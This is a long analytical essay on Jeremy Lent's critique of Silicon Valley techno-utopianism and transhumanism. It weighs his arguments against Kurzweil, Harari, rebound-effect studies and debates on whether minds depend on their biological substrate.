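# Jeremy Lent's critique of Silicon Valley techno-utopianism and transhumanism

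## Who Jeremy Lent is and what he means by a worldview of domination

Jeremy Lent is a British-born author who writes about how cultures make sense of the world and how those habits of thought affect what people do. His three main books are *The Patterning Instinct* (2017), *The Web of Meaning* (2021) and *Ecocivilization* (2026). In a 2026 interview, Scientific American's *A new book debunks the myth of human selfishness*, he described them as in effect a trilogy. In the first, he offers a diagnosis by tracing the few large worldviews that humans have held since hunter-gatherer times. In the second, he sets out an alternative that joins findings from the sciences of complex systems to Buddhist, Taoist and Indigenous thought. In the third, he asks what kind of world system would follow from that alternative. Before this work, Lent was chief financial officer of the credit card company Providian.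 In 1996 he and his wife Molly founded NextCard, an early internet credit card issuer, which he ran until 2000, according to American Banker's *NextCard Reshuffles*.

Lent criticises several related ideas common in the technology industry. Techno-utopianism is the belief that technological progress will by itself solve humanity's main problems. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the idea, uses the term to mean the merging of human and artificial intelligence, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. A techno-fix is a technical remedy for a problem whose causes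 are social or economic.

The term "techno-utopian" comes mostly from critics. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that the coming epoch would be neither utopian nor dystopian, though it would transform everything from business models to death (passage reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation). But Sarosiek (2025), reviewing one of Kurzweil's books, found that the narrative at times drifts toward techno-utopianism and passes over basic biological, social and ethical constraints.

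### From metaphor to history

Lent's thesis starts from the claim that humans instinctively look for patterns and give them meaning. He connects this instinct with the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and abstract thought. His account of how it works comes from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued that infants first link bodily experiences with symbols and that people later extend those links, by metaphor, to things they cannot see or touch. A culture's root metaphors are those that underlie much of its other thinking. People absorb them along with their language. Lent told Truthout that people eventually forget these are metaphors and believe them as fact, along with whatever seems to follow from them.

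Some of Lent's evidence comes from linguistics. Speakers of one Australian Aboriginal language use north, south, east and west where English speakers would use left, right, front and back, and they have a sense of direction that speakers of other languages often lack. Lent concludes from such cases that a language encourages certain ways of thinking without determining them. The philosopher Robert M. Ellis accepts this part of the argument in his long and mostly critical review, *‘The Patterning Instinct’ by Jeremy Lent*.

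Lent then moves from language to history. David Blanks's review of *The Patterning Instinct* reduces Lent's model to a chain in which culture produces metaphors, metaphors produce values, and values produce actions. Those actions change the environment, which in turn changes how people think. Lent calls the study of this loop "cognitive history".

Lent traces the Western version of this loop back to prehistory, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *This Take on Humanity’s Future Might Blow Your Mindset* outlines the sequence. He speculates that speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the reconstructed ancestor of most European and many South Asian languages, already saw nature and other peoples as enemies to conquer. Plato then divided the soul from the body, Christianity continued the division, and the Bible added a God who gives humankind dominion over nature. China, which Lent says these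 early invaders never reached, developed a less divided pattern of thought, in which opposites such as yin and yang depend on each other and one word means both heart and mind. The prehistoric claim is the weakest, because scholars still dispute how warlike the first Indo-European speakers were, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

Lent sees the 17th century as the decisive period, when the founders of modern science gave Europe two new root metaphors, nature as a machine and nature as something to conquer. In *Nature Is Not a Machine* (Resilience, 2021), he illustrates the first by quoting René Descartes, who saw no difference between the machines that craftsmen build and the bodies that nature composes, and Thomas Hobbes, who compared the heart to a spring and the nerves to strings. Lent attributes the second above all to Francis Bacon. His slides for an early talk quote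 Bacon's call to storm nature's "castles and strongholds" and "extend the bounds of human empire". The slides also credit Bacon with the wish to make humans "masters and possessors of nature", but that phrase is Descartes's, which shows that one thinker could hold both metaphors at once. Lent's argument depends on the two working together, since a machine has no interests of its own and so cannot be wronged by conquest.

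The central consequence, Lent argues, is that land, animals and people came to look like resources. In examples he borrows from the ecological philosopher Eileen Crist, fish became "fisheries" and farm animals became "livestock". In his account, Europeans extended this view to the inhabitants of other continents, and it underlay colonialism and eventually the global economy. Lent explains what he means by domination most plainly in the early slides. In the modern outlook, humans dominate the natural world, use it as a resource, and see the self as separate and autonomous. He hopes this will give way to an outlook in which humans guide and support the natural world, draw material and spiritual nourishment from it, and see themselves as connected to it.

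### Reductionism as a method and as a belief

Lent does not oppose science. He considers reductionism, the practice of understanding a thing by taking it apart, a great method, and credits it with electrical grids, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet. He objects to what he calls ontological reductionism, the belief that a thing is nothing more than its parts. He told Scientific American that the method answered so many questions that people concluded it must be the only valid way to make sense of anything. He argues that over the past century or so, ecology, complexity theory and the cognitive sciences have shown that the connections between things can reveal more about a system than the parts do.

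Genetics is his main example. After James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists borrowed terms from computing and spoke of programs, codes and instructions. The geneticist Walter Gilbert would open public lectures by holding up a compact disc and saying "This is you!" Lent replies that DNA does nothing alone. Proteins switch genes on and off, and the cell uses its DNA to make those proteins, so genes and proteins affect each other. Lent mistakenly presents this as a defect in Crick's "central dogma". Crick claimed that the sequence of a protein cannot pass back into DNA, and gene switching doesn't contradict that. But Lent is right that the causation is circular, and this is evidence against the image of a cell as a computer carrying out a fixed program.

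The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne defended reductionism in *Predictably, Salon publishes a new Dawkins hit piece* (2017), a scornful reply on Why Evolution Is True to an article in which Lent had attacked the biologist Richard Dawkins. Coyne holds that everything comes down to the laws of physics. He says reductionism means only that higher-level phenomena must be consistent with those laws, even if they may be impossible to predict from them with present knowledge. The two men are partly addressing different claims. Lent's evidence from ecology and cell biology counts against the view that studying parts is the only useful way to study anything, which Coyne does not defend, but not against Coyne's claim that wholes obey the same physics as their parts. Lent needs the stronger conclusion to support his claim that organisms are "intrinsically purposive", and the systems sciences support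 it less than he suggests.

### Why Lent sees techno-utopianism as an old idea

Lent regards techno-utopianism as the 17th-century worldview in new vocabulary, though its proponents usually present it as a break with the past. Dawkins wrote that life is "just bytes and bytes and bytes of digital information", and Google co-founder Larry Page has described human DNA as about 600 megabytes compressed, smaller than any modern operating system. Lent sees these as updated versions of Descartes's idea that living bodies are machines. If the body is hardware and the mind is software, then copying the mind to a more durable machine looks like a sensible engineering goal, and death looks like a fault to repair. Lent made this connection himself in the article that provoked Coyne, where he blamed the view of nature as a machine for "beguiling techno-visionaries to seek immortality by downloading their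 minds".

He applies the same reasoning to the planet. Rex Tillerson, a former chief executive of ExxonMobil, called climate change an engineering problem with engineering solutions. Lent argues in Resilience that someone who accepts that description will look for a device to correct the climate before asking why the economy depends on fossil fuels. He cites proposals to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere, which could shift rainfall around the world and would not stop the oceans acidifying. On a smaller scale, some researchers have designed tiny drones to pollinate trees as bee and butterfly populations collapse, another techno-fix that treats a symptom without addressing its cause.

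Lent considers technology necessary but insufficient, and he thinks a flawed worldview misdirects the people who build it. He has made this case to an audience with reason to resist it, on *Meaning and Connection in the Age of Technology*, a podcast from Singularity, the training company that Kurzweil co-founded.

### Do metaphors drive history?

Much of the thesis rests on the claim that ideas shape events, which reviewers who share Lent's politics have doubted. Brendan Montague wrote *Beating the system* as editor of *The Ecologist* and, by his own description, a member of Lent's target audience. He objects that Lent puts ideas before geography and economics, and never satisfactorily explains why the Industrial Revolution took place in the intellectual world of Descartes rather than that of the Neo-Confucians, the Chinese philosophers Lent most admires. Montague prefers the archaeologist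 Ian Morris's account, in which large groups of people behave in much the same way everywhere and geography explains the differences between regions. But he does not work through a case that geography explains and metaphor does not, so his review shows that Lent's explanation has a strong rival without establishing which is right.

Lent's model allows for material causes through its feedback loop. Blanks counts the loop as a strength and thinks that purely materialist histories often miss the influence of thought on environment. But a two-way loop fits almost any order of events, so to show that metaphors matter as much as he says, Lent has to compare societies that held different metaphors.

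Lent's main comparison is between Europe and China. In 1405 Admiral Zheng led a massive fleet across the Indian Ocean, set up embassies and made no attempt to exploit what he found. In 1492 Columbus reached the Caribbean with three small ships and soon considered how to profit from the inhabitants. Lent attributes the contrast to a European disposition to use knowledge for power and a Chinese disposition to use it for stability. But Ellis points out that two pages earlier Lent describes how Chinese rulers conscripted an estimated five million peasants to build the Grand Canal, half of whom died. Millions more died building the Great Wall. This is hard to reconcile with a culture that declined to use knowledge for power over people or land. Ellis adds that the two admirals may simply have had their own practical reasons for acting as they did.

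The canal and the wall are better evidence about the treatment of labourers than about the treatment of nature. Lent's own example of early hunter-gatherers is more telling about damage to nature. He believes they thought of nature as an endlessly giving parent, and that this metaphor led them to overhunt. He takes this as proof that even a harmless-looking metaphor can end in catastrophe. It also suggests that people with a gentle view of nature will strip it when they have the means, roughly as a materialist would predict.

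Ellis and Blanks think the contrast between East and West is too simple. Lent relies heavily on what leading philosophers wrote, and Ellis doubts that their ideals describe how ordinary people or rulers behaved. A philosopher may praise harmony because it is rare. Lent acknowledges Western dissenters, including Heraclitus, Leonardo da Vinci and Leibniz, and calls theirs the "moonlight traditions". Blanks still finds that the comparison "leaves out too much".

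Ellis's most useful objection is that Lent confuses having a metaphor with holding a belief. People who think of nature as a resource may conclude that they can use it up, or that they should use it sparingly and leave some for their children. Similarly, the owner of a machine can run it until it breaks or maintain it with care. Ellis would blame the habit of treating any one picture as the whole truth, which he finds in every culture. That is his own philosophical programme, and he tests it no more strictly than Lent tests his, but the distinction between metaphor and belief doesn't depend on it.

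Coyne asked for more direct evidence, such as a corporation that had used Dawkins's ideas to justify plundering the Earth. He noted that economists had built theories on self-interest since Adam Smith, two centuries before Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene* in 1976. Lent's original article drew hundreds of comments, most of them negative, which prompted him to write a follow-up, according to a reader who quotes it beneath the post on Why Evolution Is True. In it, Lent called Dawkins a highly ethical man and no proponent of laissez-faire capitalism. He said his concern was with "implicit assumptions" that spread regardless of what their author intends. This could explain why corporations would not cite Dawkins, since people don't cite assumptions they haven't noticed, but it also makes Lent's claim much harder to check.

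Lent answers readers who find all this romantic by pointing to the movement to abolish slavery and the environmental movement that followed Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. In both, small groups changed how many other people thought, with far-reaching results. These are good examples of ideas changing institutions. But both movements grew up largely inside the culture that he describes as bent on domination, so its root metaphors cannot have constrained people's thinking very tightly. Lent himself says that inherited patterns influence thought without determining it. His case against techno-utopianism needs only this weaker claim, that people who picture living things as machines tend to reach first for a mechanical remedy. The remarks of Page and Tillerson illustrate this tendency but do not measure it. The age of the metaphor behind a particular remedy does not help to show whether the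 remedy would work.

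## The promise of technological rescue: the singularity, human enhancement and efficiency

Ray Kurzweil, a Google researcher who began working on AI as a teenager in the 1960s, makes the most ambitious promise of technological rescue. His programme rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he explains that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calculates that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was finishing the book as it had in 2005, which means the amount doubled about every sixteen months. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only part of this trend. Kurzweil's figures begin long before the transistor, and he expects the trend to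 continue after engineers can shrink transistors no further.

Kurzweil derives a timetable from this curve. By 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. In the 2030s people will connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, so that AI extends people instead of competing with them. By 2045 this will have expanded human intelligence "many millions-fold", though he has also put the figure at a billion, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He also expects medicine to defeat ageing. The New Republic reports that he expects the first people to reach "longevity escape velocity" this decade, the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to their lives for every year that passes.

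Kurzweil doesn't think any of this will go well automatically. He warns of engineered pandemics, self-replicating machines and mass unemployment, and writes that if people handle the transition badly "our very survival is in question". His forecasting record is uneven. When he first made the 2029 forecast in 1999, many thought it preposterous, and it no longer seems far-fetched. But in 2005 he expected that people in the 2020s would routinely carry microscopic robots in their blood to keep them healthy and sharpen their minds, and nobody does. The law of accelerating returns describes the price of computing, but a treatment for ageing still has to go through human trials, which take years however cheap computing becomes.

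### Lent's three trajectories

In *The Future Is What We Make of It* (2017), which outlines the last chapter of *The Patterning Instinct*, Lent wrote that artificial intelligence "may soon transcend our own" and that engineers might rewrite human DNA to produce an enhanced species. At the time, his objection was about who would benefit from these technologies.

Lent compares civilization to a satellite with faulty controls, which may burn up in the atmosphere, fly off into space or, with great care, settle into a stable orbit. Burning up stands for collapse, after which he expects our descendants to live in agrarian societies where draught animals and slaves supply the energy for small elites. Flying off stands for Technosplit, in which an enhanced rich minority effectively becomes a separate species. The stable orbit is what he calls a Great Transformation of values and institutions. It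 would probably include a United Nations with real powers over the global commons, and corporations with a legal duty to people and the environment as well as to profit. Innovation would continue, directed towards sustainable consumption and shared access. Lent concedes that income inequality would still be massive, though it would be shrinking.

Lent takes his account of collapse from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. A society that finds a new source of energy, such as irrigation or conquered peoples, grows larger and more complex as it exploits that source. It then responds to each new problem with more of what worked before, such as officials, soldiers and infrastructure. The easy gains come first, so each further investment in complexity brings a smaller return. Tainter writes, in a passage reproduced in indi.ca's *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse*, that the benefits decline "at first gradually,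 then with accelerated force". Rome ended up spending more to administer its empire as the empire yielded less. Lent thinks fossil fuels have put modern civilization in a similar position, where the growing burden is the damage from carbon emissions.

Lent himself sets out the technological optimists' reply, which is that Moore's law and the convergence of several fast-moving technologies may amount to a new and potentially limitless energy source, to which Tainter's theory would not apply. He answers that purely technical solutions tend to miss deeper structural problems, often create bigger ones, and are likely to widen the gap between rich and poor. That may well be true, but it does not show that the returns on technology will diminish.

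Moore's law itself provides better evidence for Tainter's side. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that each doubling of chip density took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The doublings continued, but with the growing effort that Tainter describes. Kurzweil would answer that machines will soon do the research. If AI can do research at a falling cost, the optimists' reply to Tainter becomes much stronger than it was in 2017. They would still need a source of cheap power, because computing consumes energy. Kurzweil is counting on solar power and eventually fusion.

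Lent does not name Kurzweil in this essay or in his 2026 article on AI. But the reply he attributes to optimists is very close to Kurzweil's talk of "convergent, exponential technological trends", so his objections to it apply to Kurzweil whether or not Lent had him in mind. In *Technosplit* (2017), Lent also complained that futurists "ignore" the billions of people who will have no realistic chance of getting enhancements. This criticism fits Kurzweil less well, because he had been explaining since at least 2005 why he thinks those people will get them.

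### Who would get the enhancements

Lent illustrates the existing gap between rich and poor by writing that the OECD countries, a group of mostly wealthy states with less than 20% of the world's people, consume 86% of its goods and services, while the poorest 20% consume 1.3%. These figures were about twenty years old when he used them. Global Policy Forum gives the same percentages for 1998, as shares of private consumption spending. The 86% is the share consumed by the fifth of humanity living in the highest-income countries, a group Lent appears to have relabelled as the OECD. India Environment Portal's *Growing apart* (1998) attributes the figure to the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1998*.

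The world has changed a good deal since, mostly because Asia has grown. OECD members now produce roughly three fifths of world output at market exchange rates, so their share of consumption must be well below 86%. Lent's hunger figures are also too high. He wrote that a billion people go hungry and nearly another billion are chronically undernourished, but the UN's food agency counted about 815 million undernourished people in total for 2016. Inequality between individuals is still extreme. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest tenth of humanity receives 52% of income and the poorest half 8.5%. Lent's starting point therefore still holds, but these numbers do not support his prediction of an "ever-increasing gap" between a rich minority and everyone else.

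Kurzweil's main reply is that technology gets cheaper. Joseph Ting, an Australian public health academic, wrote to him that elites might use enhancement to outlive and exploit everyone else. In their exchange, *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (2014), Kurzweil answered that information technology gets about 50% cheaper at a steady rate. He argued that only the rich can afford a new device while it still works badly, and that "by the time a technology is perfected it is almost free". His example was mobile phones, which had gone from a luxury to about six billion in use in fifteen years. Ting accepted the example but replied that a phone without internet access is not equivalent to the latest iPhone, and he expected a similar difference in quality to persist between the best enhancements and the cheap ones.

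Kurzweil is mostly concerned with how well the worst-off live. He told PBS that wealthier people would have more but that free, open-source information would let everyone else live very well. Lent's Technosplit is a claim about the gap between the two groups, which can widen even as everyone becomes better off. If enhanced people compete with unenhanced people for work and power, that gap will matter even to those whose own lives have improved.

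Kurzweil's best medical example also supports Lent's argument more than his own. He pointed out in 2005 that AIDS drugs had once cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year and were approaching one hundred dollars in poor countries. Prices fell largely because Indian manufacturers sold generic copies and because campaigners and governments fought to let them, so the timing depended on politics. Kurzweil himself called it tragic that rich countries had been so slow to share the drugs, which led to millions of deaths. In his recent book he says that the powers of AI should be equally distributed, but he doesn't make clear who would ensure this. David Honigmann, reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, called him "a master of all sciences except politics".

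The sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic governments should test enhancements for safety and then provide them to everyone through public health systems. He agrees with Lent that markets will not share the benefits fairly. Hughes sees this as a reason for public funding, whereas Lent thinks avoiding Technosplit requires a change in society's core values and a different global economy.

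Existing products give each of them some support. In 2025 the American company Orchid was charging about $2,500 to sequence the genome of each embryo from in vitro fertilization (IVF), not including the IVF itself. Its competitor Herasight, which also predicts intelligence, charged up to $50,000. These services are for people with money, and they are a long way from producing a new species. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average with the predictors then available, although companies now claim more. Editing embryos could in principle do much more than choosing among them. The startup Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing, but Congress forbids the US drug regulator to consider trials of it, and no company was offering edited babies.

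Gene editing has gone further as a treatment for disease. Casgevy, the first approved medicine to use the editing tool CRISPR, treats sickle-cell disease by altering a patient's own blood stem cells. Its American list price is $2.2 million. The National Health Service in England pays for it for eligible patients, much as Hughes would want. Yet about three quarters of babies with sickle-cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where hardly anyone can get the treatment. Hughes's remedy can therefore work within a rich country and still leave the division that worries Lent most, between that country and poor ones. For now that division is in medical care, and only enhancements far more powerful than any now on sale could turn it into a division between two kinds of human.

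### Efficiency and the Jevons paradox

In *AI and Ecocivilization* (2026), Lent rejects the idea that the economy might keep growing without exhausting the planet if engineers can make the same goods with less material and energy. This promise of efficiency is more modest than the singularity, and many more people believe in it. Lent argues that under global capitalism efficiency improvements "inevitably become launchpads for further exploitation", because firms use the savings to produce more and increase their returns. He derives this from what he calls Windigo's Law, that capital will exploit every new opportunity in its search for greater returns, and says studies have confirmed it for virtually every material efficiency improvement over a fifty-year period.

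The underlying idea is the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had made coal power cheaper and that England was burning more coal as a result. Whether greater efficiency increases coal use depends on how strongly demand responds. If new engines get twice as much work from each tonne, a factory that burns 100 tonnes a year will burn more only if the work it does with coal more than doubles.

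- If the factory does the same amount of work as before, it burns 50 tonnes.
- If cheaper power leads it to do 60% more work, it burns 80 tonnes. Economists call this a 60% rebound, because 30 of the 50 tonnes saved have gone.
- If it does exactly twice as much work, it burns 100 tonnes again.
- If it does two and a half times as much work, it burns 125 tonnes.

When efficiency doubles, resource use falls if demand less than doubles and rises if demand more than doubles. Only the second case is the Jevons paradox, which economists also call backfire.

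Lent's article does not name the study behind his fifty-year claim, but it closely matches Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*. Christopher Magee of MIT and Tessaleno Devezas of the University of Beira Interior in Portugal wanted to know whether technical progress reduces the total use of a material, which they call absolute dematerialization. Their condition for it is:

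population growth − *k* + *ε* × (*k* + growth in income per head) < 0

Here *k* is the yearly rate of technical improvement and *ε* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1% or incomes rise by 1%. With population growing at 1% a year, incomes at 3% and an elasticity of 0.5, technology has to improve by more than 5% a year for use of the material to fall. When the elasticity is 1, the two *k* terms cancel out, so no rate of improvement can reduce use of the material.

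They applied this test to 57 cases: 40 chemicals and metals, four kinds of computer and electronic hardware, and 13 energy technologies. None was dematerializing. But the data for the 40 chemicals and metals all end by 1972, so they also looked at 69 materials between 1960 and 2010. Use of six had fallen: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, tellurium, thallium and wool. Legal restrictions on toxic substances explained four of these declines, and buyers had probably switched from tellurium and wool to other materials. If this paper is Lent's source, his fifty years must refer to this second set, and "virtually every" could describe the 63 of 69 materials whose use had not fallen.

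The evidence is weaker than his wording. The second set shows that the use of most materials rose during a half-century in which the world's population more than doubled and people grew richer, but it does not isolate the effect of any efficiency improvement. The first set is meant to isolate that effect, but it uses falling prices to measure technical progress and relies on the assumption that demand responds equally to lower prices and higher incomes. Some of its results are also very close. Production of transistors and hard disk drives grew at exactly the rate at which their costs fell, and both fail the test only because the authors add 2% a year for population growth. That may count population twice, since total production already grows with the number of buyers.

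Silicon, the first example in MIT's article about the research, *Technological progress alone won't stem resource use*, is similarly ambiguous. Silicon consumption rose by 345% over about four decades, but according to the paper, the economy grew by 472% in the same period and much of the extra silicon was not used in electronics.

Magee and Devezas drew a narrower conclusion than Lent does, that governments cannot rely on unfettered technological change to reduce material use. The exceptions they found count against the word "inevitably". Use of asbestos and mercury declined under capitalism because governments restricted them. Tonnage is also a poor guide to harm, since a tonne of mercury does far more damage than a tonne of sand. That problem underlies the Breakthrough Institute's *How Much Does Material Consumption Matter for the Environment?*

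Direct estimates of the rebound in energy use support the same conclusion. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings engineers expect. A rebound of that size is a serious problem for climate plans that count every saving in full, but it is still well short of the 100% at which efficiency saves no energy.

Some countries have also cut pollution while their economies grew, which economists call absolute decoupling. Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues (2019) studied 18 developed economies whose carbon dioxide emissions fell between 2005 and 2015, and attributed the fall mainly to renewable energy replacing fossil fuels and to lower energy use. The world's total use of energy and materials has shown no similar decoupling. Kemp-Benedict (2017), in *Dematerialization, Decoupling, and Productivity Change*, found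 only relative decoupling, in which resource use grows more slowly than the economy. Lent's argument is strongest when applied to this global total. The national cases suggest that the kind of energy people use matters as much as how efficiently they use it. Magee and Devezas cite research on Sweden that credits part of its fall in emissions to political decisions about fuel. Lent remarks that even AI-designed fusion would feed exploitation. If the power were clean, using more of it would add little carbon, though people could still use it to cut down more forest or dig more mines.

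### The case of data centres

Data centres may look like an example of the Jevons paradox, since their electricity use keeps climbing even as chips become more efficient. They used about 485 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they would reach 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That is growth of more than 15% a year, but from a low base. The New Republic, reviewing Kurzweil in 2024, repeated a forecast that computation would use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2026, but data centres used less than 2% in 2025.

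The same industry also provides a counterexample. Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated that computing in data centres rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only 6%. Efficiency kept pace with demand for most of a decade under the economic system that Lent blames, but demand then grew faster than efficiency.

Growth in electricity use does not by itself show that efficiency caused it. To measure a rebound, researchers would have to estimate how much computing people would have bought if chips had not improved. Cheaper computing has probably increased demand, but so have more capable AI models and investors willing to pay for capacity years before any return.

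## Lent's open letter to Yuval Noah Harari

Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is a less obvious target for Lent than Kurzweil because he promises no rescue. He expects people to spend this century trying to defeat death but doubts they will succeed soon. But by late 2018 his first two popular books had sold 12 million copies, and his admirers included Barack Obama, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Harari made his name by arguing that money, nations and religions are fictions that hold societies together because people share them. In the open letter *Yuval Harari*, Lent (2018) argued that Harari relied on four unacknowledged fictions of his own: that nature is a machine, that there is no alternative to liberalism, that life is meaningless so it is best to do nothing, and that humanity's future is a spectator sport.

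### What *Homo Deus* forecasts

Lent draws mainly on *Homo Deus* (English edition 2016) and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). In *Homo Deus*, Harari predicts that humanity will pursue immortality, happiness and godlike powers now that famine, plague and war have become manageable. He expects people to start doing this gradually. First, a couple at risk of passing on a fatal disease tests its embryos and discards the affected ones. Other couples then pick the best of several healthy embryos. Later parents correct a gene linked to depression or add a better memory, partly because they fear the neighbours are doing the same.

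His forecast about work starts from a claim about biology. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book, argues in three steps:

1. Every animal, including *Homo sapiens*, is a collection of algorithms that natural selection has shaped. An algorithm is a set of steps for making calculations and reaching decisions.
2. The material of a calculator makes no difference to the calculation. Two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
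3. So machines running non-organic algorithms should eventually be able to equal or outdo anything that living things do.

Harari also argues that specialisation makes workers easier to replace. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to shape spear points, find edible mushrooms and track a mammoth, but a taxi driver or a cardiologist needs a much narrower set of skills. AI can therefore take their jobs without coming close to the full range of human abilities. He cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

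Harari uses the term "useless class" for people whom no employer or army would need. In a 2017 Carnegie Council talk on *Homo Deus*, he explained why they would lose more than wages. Twentieth-century governments, including brutal ones, paid for schools and hospitals because they needed millions of healthy workers and soldiers, and that reason would disappear. Meanwhile, the rich could buy biological advantages and split humanity into castes. Both Harari and Lent fear this future, which is nearly the same as Lent's Technosplit.

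Harari thinks a worldview he calls "dataism" might replace humanism. Humanists treat human feelings as the highest authority, so the customer is always right and the voter knows best. Dataists value the flow of information above all and trust whichever system processes it best. In Harari's example, a Kindle would monitor a reader's heartbeat and expression during *War and Peace*, and Amazon would then know the reader's personality well enough to recommend a spouse or a political candidate. Dataists value human experience only for its use in processing data, so they would have little reason to protect people once machines could process data better.

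### Is nature a machine?

In *21 Lessons*, Harari called feelings "biochemical mechanisms" and attributed people's choices to "billions of neurons calculating". Lent answers that living things differ in kind from even the most complicated machine. A computer's owner can copy a program to another computer because the program is separate from the circuits that run it. An organism has no such division between software and hardware. A neuron's physical makeup determines how it behaves, and the information it transmits does not exist apart from that material. For example, a brain stores memories partly by changing the connections between its neurons, so it contains no separate file for anyone to copy.

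Lent also quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio as calling Harari's assumptions "not scientifically sound" and his conclusions "certainly wrong". In *The Strange Order of Things* (2018), Damasio argued that organisms use algorithms, for example in their genetic machinery, but are not algorithms themselves. They consist of living cells that can suffer damage and die, and he thinks feelings depend on that vulnerability.

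In Harari's defense, he ends *Homo Deus* with the question "Are organisms really just algorithms, and is life really just data processing?" He calls the idea a dogma and says that examining it critically is the century's most urgent political and economic project. Public Discourse (2018) objects that he gives readers no serious reason to doubt the supposed consensus before he questions it. That is a little unfair, since Harari admits that nobody knows how data flows could produce subjective experience. But he was less cautious at Davos in January 2018, where he described "organisms are algorithms" as the biggest insight of the modern life sciences, according to The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* (2018).

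Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have treated the mind as a kind of computation since the 1960s, so *A Big History of the Future*, in the Sydney Review of Books, goes too far in suggesting that only Harari has ever made this claim. But Harari was wrong to present a disputed philosophical position as something biologists had established.

A second defence is that Harari describes dataism without endorsing it. Dataism combines a judgement about what matters with a factual claim about what organisms are. Harari keeps his distance from the judgement, warning that dataists could treat humans as humans have treated other animals and asking what the world would lose if unconscious algorithms replaced conscious minds. But he mostly accepts the factual claim, which is the part that Lent attacks.

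Lent misstates Harari's position by saying Harari believes consciousness is nothing more than a series of algorithms. Harari's forecast depends on his argument that intelligence is "decoupling from consciousness", so a machine could do a doctor's work without feeling anything. An argument that machines cannot feel therefore does not refute his prediction about jobs.

### Animate and conceptual intelligence

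Lent developed his own account of intelligence five years later in *To Counter AI Risk, We Must Develop an Integrated Intelligence* (2023), published in Resilience. He defines intelligence as the ability to perceive or infer information and use it for adaptive behaviour. By that definition, intelligence exists throughout the living world. Plants sense their surroundings, store memories and share resources. A single cell controls which molecules cross its membrane, repairs itself and determines when to divide. Lent calls this animate intelligence. He calls the abstract reasoning that IQ tests measure conceptual intelligence, and he thinks Western culture since Descartes has mistaken it for the whole of intelligence.

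He argues that human conceptual intelligence grows out of animate intelligence, because abstract ideas start from the bodily metaphors that Lakoff described. He says compassion, integrity and wisdom arise when thoughts, feelings and sensations work together. He calls this integrated intelligence and compares it with the Chinese word *tiren*, which means knowing something with the whole body as well as the mind. He describes machine intelligence, by contrast, as "purely analytical" and "nothing other than a pattern recognition device".

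Those two descriptions of AI do not fit together well. Lent compares his distinction to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between intuitive and analytical thinking. But Kahneman treats pattern recognition as intuitive, as when a chess master sees a strong move at a glance, and the neural networks behind modern AI learned to recognise faces and speech long before they could reason reliably through several steps. These networks do differ from living things, since they have no body to keep alive and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings about its condition, but this is not a difference between analysis and intuition.

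### Could a mind run on silicon?

Substrate independence is the claim that a mind is a pattern that could run on any suitable material. Lent accepts it for AI but rejects it for humans. His evidence from neurons is sound, but it does not settle whether human minds are substrate independent. A pendulum clock has no software either, since its timekeeping is inseparable from the weight and length of its parts, yet a quartz watch keeps the same time. A computer simulation of a stomach, however, digests nothing. Much of the dispute depends on whether a mind is more like timekeeping or digestion.

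The philosopher David Chalmers defended the first answer in 1995 with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their experiences. If their experience faded along the way, they would think normally but be completely wrong about what they felt. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the right organisation is enough for experience, whatever the material.

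Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts the assumption that a chip could do everything a neuron does. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that a neuron's signalling is closely tied to its chemistry and to keeping itself alive. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, and points out that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Seth supports Lent's position better than the letter does because he explains why the material might matter, though he presents his view as plausible rather than proven.

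The biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University has evidence against a strict division between organisms and machines. His group briefly disrupted the electrical signals between cells in pieces of flatworm. Some pieces grew into two-headed worms, which grew two heads again when cut, although their DNA had not changed. Levin compares the genes to hardware and the electrical pattern to software that an experimenter can rewrite. At least for body shape, this contradicts Lent's statement that organisms have nothing like a split between hardware and software. Levin titled a 2025 essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, and he treats both descriptions as tools that suit different purposes. Like Lent, he finds intelligence in single cells, but he takes this as a reason to expect minds in unfamiliar materials too.

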